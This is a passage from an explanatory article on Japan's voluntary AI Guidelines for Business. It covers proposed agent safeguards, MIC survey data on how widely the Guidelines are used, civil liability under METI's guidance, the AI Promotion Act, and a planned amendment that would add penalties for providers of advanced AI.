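| Least privilege | Limit the data the model can consult | Minimise access to tools and other software | Check regularly that the agent stays within its permissions |
| Stopping abnormal behaviour | Build in a "circuit breaker" that detects a fault and halts the agent | Monitor the whole service | Set out how staff will stop the agent |
| Human approval | Design the model to work with human approval | Supply the means, such as approval requests in a chat | Design the approval procedure |

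The proposal also includes some of what panel members requested before version 1.2, such as dividing responsibility between people and AI. For physical AI, it lists emergency stop buttons, physical limits on movement, and safety devices that work independently of the software. When several agents work together, companies would pay more attention to shared logs and incident reporting. The proposal could still change, and the secretariat has asked whether the material on agents should have its own chapter.

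The table makes it easier to see which company is responsible for what. Version 1.2 already has separate advice for each role, but a reader has to compare three appendices to find out who should be able to stop an agent. With the three columns side by side, the company using the booking agent could ask the provider whether it monitors the service, and notice if nobody has arranged a way to switch the agent off.

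The tasks in the business user's column are demanding, however. A small travel agency would have to review logs, check permissions, write procedures for approval and emergencies, and train its staff. 日本時事新聞 compares the list to work for a large company's IT department. Even large companies may struggle, because a company can't review an agent's logs if it doesn't know the agent exists. At the March meeting, Sakuma, another panel member, cited a survey by the AI Governance Association, an industry group, in which about 90% of respondents didn't know whether their outside partners used AI. Only 47 companies gave valid answers, so the figure is rough.

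The secretariat has asked panel members whether any of the items would be too difficult. One solution would be to list a few minimum steps for small users separately from the rest. Providers could also sell agents with narrow permissions, approval requests switched on and an obvious way to stop them. The travel agency would then only have to make a few decisions instead of designing the safeguards itself.

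The ministries also plan to make the main text easier to read by shortening the seven-page preface, moving the history to the end and putting the examples from companies in a separate volume. Those examples come mostly from technology companies and from developers and providers, so the ministries want more from small firms and businesses that use AI. These changes should make the main text shorter, but a shorter preface won't reduce the number of things a business user has to do.

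The new list of risks is harder to judge because the working group's papers aren't public. The group met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October, and moved from a list of risks to a method for classifying them and a draft statement of basic principles. The ministries withheld the secretariat's explanatory papers for all three meetings, and the minutes record only that members held a discussion, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The related paper for the 30 October meeting was for panel members only.

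Under the charter, meetings and papers are public in principle, but the chair or whoever submits a paper can withhold it when they consider this necessary. On the page where they publish the group's documents, the ministries have given no reason for withholding papers. Doing so could keep companies from rewriting their checklists around a draft that later changes, and it may let members speak more freely about weaknesses in their own industry. But the ministries could protect individual members' remarks and still release the draft list and the method of classification.

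Under the current timetable, MIC's panel will discuss the wording once or twice more, and members of the panel and its parent conference will comment on it. The conference will consider the final text in early March 2027, and the ministries aim to publish it later that month. Unless the ministries release a draft before then, small businesses will first see the new risks when they are already expected to take those risks into account.

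## Do the Guidelines have any effect without legal force?

The best evidence on whether companies use the Guidelines comes from two web surveys by MIC. The first ran from 2 to 18 October 2024 (MIC, *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果*, 2024), and the second from 15 October to 7 November 2025 (MIC summary, February 2026).

| | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industry associations approached | 3 | 5 |
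| Replies | 80, from 70 firms | 120, from 112 firms |
| Department knows the Guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Firm also shares or uses them company-wide | 19% | 35% |
| Department has used them for AI governance | 40% | 46% |

With samples this small, the six-point rise in use could easily be due to chance. The rise in company-wide sharing is less likely to be, but MIC also changed whom it surveyed. In 2024 it reached respondents through associations for deep learning, IT services and corporate IT. In 2025 it added the ITU Association of Japan and the AI Governance Association, whose members are presumably more interested in such guidance than most firms.

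Neither survey is representative of Japanese business as a whole. In the first, 61% of the replies came from IT and communications. According to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), the adoption rate for generative AI is only 8.9% in health and care and 12.4% in logistics and transport. The ministries began a wider survey on 7 October 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that it will cover local governments, 14 associations under MIC and 18 under METI. Its results should show more clearly whether the Guidelines have reached hospitals and haulage firms.

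Reported use can also be minimal. Of the 32 departments that had used the Guidelines by October 2024, 24 had written or updated internal rules with them, and only one had cited them in an agreement with an outside party. Only seven of the 80 respondents had used the checklist or worksheet. In MIC's February 2025 summary of the survey and follow-up interviews, companies complain that the text is too long and too abstract to apply, and one had tried to read it and given up.

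Respondents to the 2025 survey could pick up to five governance concerns that mattered most to them. Security came first with 67 mentions, followed by false information with 59 and privacy with 48. Bias in the model got 11, explaining how the firm follows the principles got six, and fair competition got one. Firms seem to care most about failures that would also hurt them, though many may not use AI to judge people, which would make bias a smaller problem for them.

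### Company rules, contracts and certification

LY Corporation told MIC's panel in October 2026 that it consults the Guidelines when turning abstract policies into specific rules, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company set up a department for AI ethics and governance in October 2023, before the Guidelines came out, and relies on internal rules, an advice desk and compulsory training for all staff. An employee who breaks an internal rule answers to the company, so voluntary guidance can become compulsory for the people who build or use a system, although the company can change the rule whenever it likes.

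If a contract requires a supplier to follow the Guidelines, that term binds the supplier like any other and is hard to change unilaterally. However, a customer would struggle to prove a breach of wording such as "to the reasonable extent". One vendor told MIC that some customers think they must follow the Guidelines to the letter and ask their suppliers to do the same. This worried the vendor because the ministries intend each business to adapt the text to its own circumstances.

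The Guidelines' effect depends partly on bargaining power. According to METI's minutes of a December 2024 panel meeting, one member pointed out that Japanese firms are mostly providers or users of generative AI, while the developers are often foreign. The member said that only the Japanese firms might then follow the Guidelines, which would leave the provider caught between its customers and the developer. For example, a hotel chain can demand an explanation of its screening system from a small software firm, but the software firm may not get the information it needs from a large American developer.

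Government purchasing could have more influence, because suppliers must meet the buyer's terms to win a contract. Panel members at the same meeting reported that public bodies found the Guidelines hard to use, and heard that the Digital Agency, MIC and METI were working on guidance for government procurement and use of AI. The central government's guideline on generative AI followed in May 2025. The Digital Agency now plans to expand it to cover agents, and told MIC's panel in October 2026 that it would consider using the text on agents from a revised version of the Guidelines. A company that ignores advice on, say, limiting an agent's permissions may therefore face it as a requirement when bidding for government work.

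In 2026 ASPIC, an association of cloud service companies, set up a certification scheme for services with generative AI built in. 日本時事新聞 reports that ASPIC based the scheme on government policy, chiefly the Guidelines. A third party confirms that the company discloses such things as which model it uses and whether it trains on customers' inputs. ASPIC has certified 336 cloud services under a similar scheme that dates from 2008, so there is some demand for such certification. The new certificate covers only disclosure, so customers still have to judge whether the disclosed practices are good.

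### Negligence

The Guidelines may matter most after something has gone wrong. Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, a person can claim damages from someone whose negligence caused a loss. Negligence means that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed in a duty to avoid it. Courts expect more care when the activity is more dangerous and the possible harm is more serious.

In August 2025, METI officials warned a study group that companies might neglect AI governance because its connection with liability was unclear, as METI's slides for the meeting record. The group's work led to METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), published on 9 April. METI's answer, in the Japanese text of the guidance, is that following the Guidelines does not prove a company careful and departing from them does not prove it negligent. They can still count as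 evidence in two ways:

- If a company used the Guidelines to analyse risks and an unusual one still caught it out, this supports its claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.
- If the company took practical measures in proportion to the risks it did foresee, a court is less likely to find that it failed in its duty to avoid harm.

If a rejected applicant sued the hotel chain for discrimination, the chain could produce its risk analysis, its records of pass rates and the recruiter's notes. A chain that had ignored the Guidelines would have less evidence, and the applicant could point out that the ministries had warned of this risk. In that passage, METI discusses only how the Guidelines can help a defendant, but they could presumably help a claimant too.

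METI distinguishes between AI that assists a person's judgment and AI that replaces it. If AI assists a recruiter who makes the final decision, a court would ask whether the recruiter took proper care. The software firm would rarely be liable to the applicant, provided it had explained the system's limits. METI cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a satnav onto a narrow road, scratched the car on an overhanging tree and sued the manufacturers. The Fukushima District Court rejected the claim because the driver was in the best position to judge the road. Providers who follow the Guidelines' advice to explain a system's limits therefore also protect themselves from lawsuits.

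Where no person checks each result, METI suggests looking at how the company designed and ran the whole process. It takes this approach from cases about cash machines that paid out to people who had no right to the money. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that a bank had to show care in setting up and managing the payment system as a whole. Following the governance cycle in the Guidelines, which includes monitoring and regular reviews, would give such a company useful evidence of such care.

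All this is METI's reading of the law, and courts need not adopt it. METI says there are too few precedents on AI to settle the matter. To keep its examples simple, the study group also left out open-source AI and cases where the developer, provider and user are three separate companies, even though the Guidelines divide up the work for just such cases.

A new government panel is looking at who should be liable when an AI agent makes a purchase nobody intended. It first met on 24 November 2026 and hopes to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). 日本時事新聞 adds that the panel scheduled its second meeting for 3 December and plans to settle a basic approach to regulation by the end of the year.

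### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's laws on personal data and copyright bind companies regardless of the Guidelines. Japan also has a law specifically about AI, the AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office.

The Act mostly sets out duties for the government. In an August 2026 newsletter, One Asia Lawyers, a network of law firms, reviews the Act's 28 articles and finds only one on how businesses should behave. Under Article 7, they must try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with national and local government measures. The Act has no penalties. Under Article 16, the government collects information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. One Asia Lawyers notes press reports that the government may also name companies in some cases, which would strengthen the Guidelines' appeal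 to reputation.

Article 13 calls for a national guideline on the proper development and use of AI. The government's AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, adopted one on 19 December 2025. The national guideline's ten elements match the ten common principles in the Guidelines almost exactly, and it isn't binding either. It asks developers and other businesses to set up AI governance, be transparent, make systems safe, plan for outages and consider data owners' interests. It also asks businesses whose AI has a large influence on society to look at ways to share profits with data owners.

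Japan now has two official sets of voluntary guidance with nearly the same principles, and the Act requires the government to produce only the shorter one, the Article 13 guideline. One Asia Lawyers recommends taking general direction from the Act and that guideline, and using MIC and METI's text as the practical manual. That seems sensible, since MIC and METI's text contains the checklist and the advice for each role.

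### The plan for penalties

The government is now preparing to make part of this binding. On 27 November 2026 its AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend the Act, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and the state would gain stronger powers, backed by penalties. Jiji believes the panel has companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Companies would also have to report serious incidents to the government, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on 29 November. The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to parliament.

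More is known about the draft outline that a Cabinet Office working group produced on 18 November, though the later version may differ. The draft covers AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI whose unexpected behaviour could cause serious disruption. A provider would face a penalty for refusing to report to the government or for disobeying an order, as 日本時事新聞 explains, but not simply for taking too few precautions. The law would apply to foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan.

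The draft has no capability threshold and no maximum fine. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, and California's law caps civil penalties at $1 million.

One reason for the change is that some companies did not cooperate when the government investigated under Article 16, according to the working group, which doesn't name the companies or describe the investigations. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) describes two comments from the group's first meeting on 28 October. One member suggested that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another pointed out that Article 16 deals with harm that has already happened, so it is unclear whether the government can demand a report when harm is only likely.

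Very little would change for most readers of the Guidelines. The working group wants binding rules only for highly capable systems that pose one of the specified risks, and would leave everything else to existing laws and guidelines. It is also reluctant to impose the same duties on a company that only builds someone else's regulated model into its own product. The hotel chain, its software supplier and a travel agency with a booking agent would therefore probably carry on as before.

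The law would require the few companies it covers to do some of what the Guidelines and the G7 code now recommend, including taking safety measures and reporting incidents. Anthropic's Japanese arm has asked the government to let reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards the new duty. Parliamentary committees made a similar request when they passed the original Act. If the government agreed, companies that wrote a voluntary G7 report would have less legally required paperwork, which might persuade more of them to write one.

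### Should more of it be binding?

The main argument against voluntary guidance is that it has the least effect on the companies that most need it. A careful firm pays for testing and documentation that a careless competitor skips, and customers may not be able to tell the difference. Shimamura, a member of the ministries' panels, made the basic point in March 2024, and one provider in MIC's first survey worried that following the Guidelines could put it at a disadvantage for this reason. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the Cabinet Office working group that voluntary efforts by AI developers were insufficient, and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models.

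Some legal experts raised the question of binding rules before the Guidelines came out. In February 2024, Tonomura, Okada, Ikugai and colleagues presented a draft on legal governance to a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). They compared the rules for frontier models emerging in Europe, the United States and China, and asked whether Japan needed its own. Tonomura, Okada and Ikugai now sit on the working group.

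Google argued that rigid rules for frontier AI would be unwise. It asked the working group not to impose duties that companies must meet before offering a system, and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that have actually caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, worried that the law would mainly burden Japanese firms if it doesn't reach foreign services in practice. The draft partly addresses both concerns, since it covers foreign services and has no direct penalties. But waiting for actual harm before requiring a report makes little sense for a biological weapon, and any law would be difficult to enforce against a company with no office in Japan.

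The case for keeping most of the Guidelines voluntary is that AI has too many uses for one set of detailed duties. A system that reads scans and one that sorts hotel applications can both be unfair or inaccurate, but they need different tests and have different acceptable error rates. Other laws also already cover some of the harm. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) called for relying primarily on voluntary action, supplemented by soft law and only as much hard law as necessary. The government's AI study group likewise recommended combining laws and guidelines in February 2025. Members of the 2026 working group warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law, and said companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a rule applied to them.

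The surveys give this view some support. Many of the companies that don't use the Guidelines say they plan to, and their complaints are mostly about length, vague wording and a lack of examples. A fine wouldn't teach a small firm what "reasonable" monitoring involves, but shorter instructions and worked examples probably would.

That argument is weaker where the company's interests differ from other people's. A hotel chain has good reasons to keep hackers out, but fewer to tell a rejected applicant why the system gave a low score. Existing law helps only if the applicant can find out enough to bring a claim, and the Guidelines give the applicant no right to an explanation. A narrow legal duty to explain such decisions could fix this without making all ten principles binding. The November draft doesn't include such a duty, because it deals with cyberattacks, weapons and AI that behaves in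 unexpected ways.
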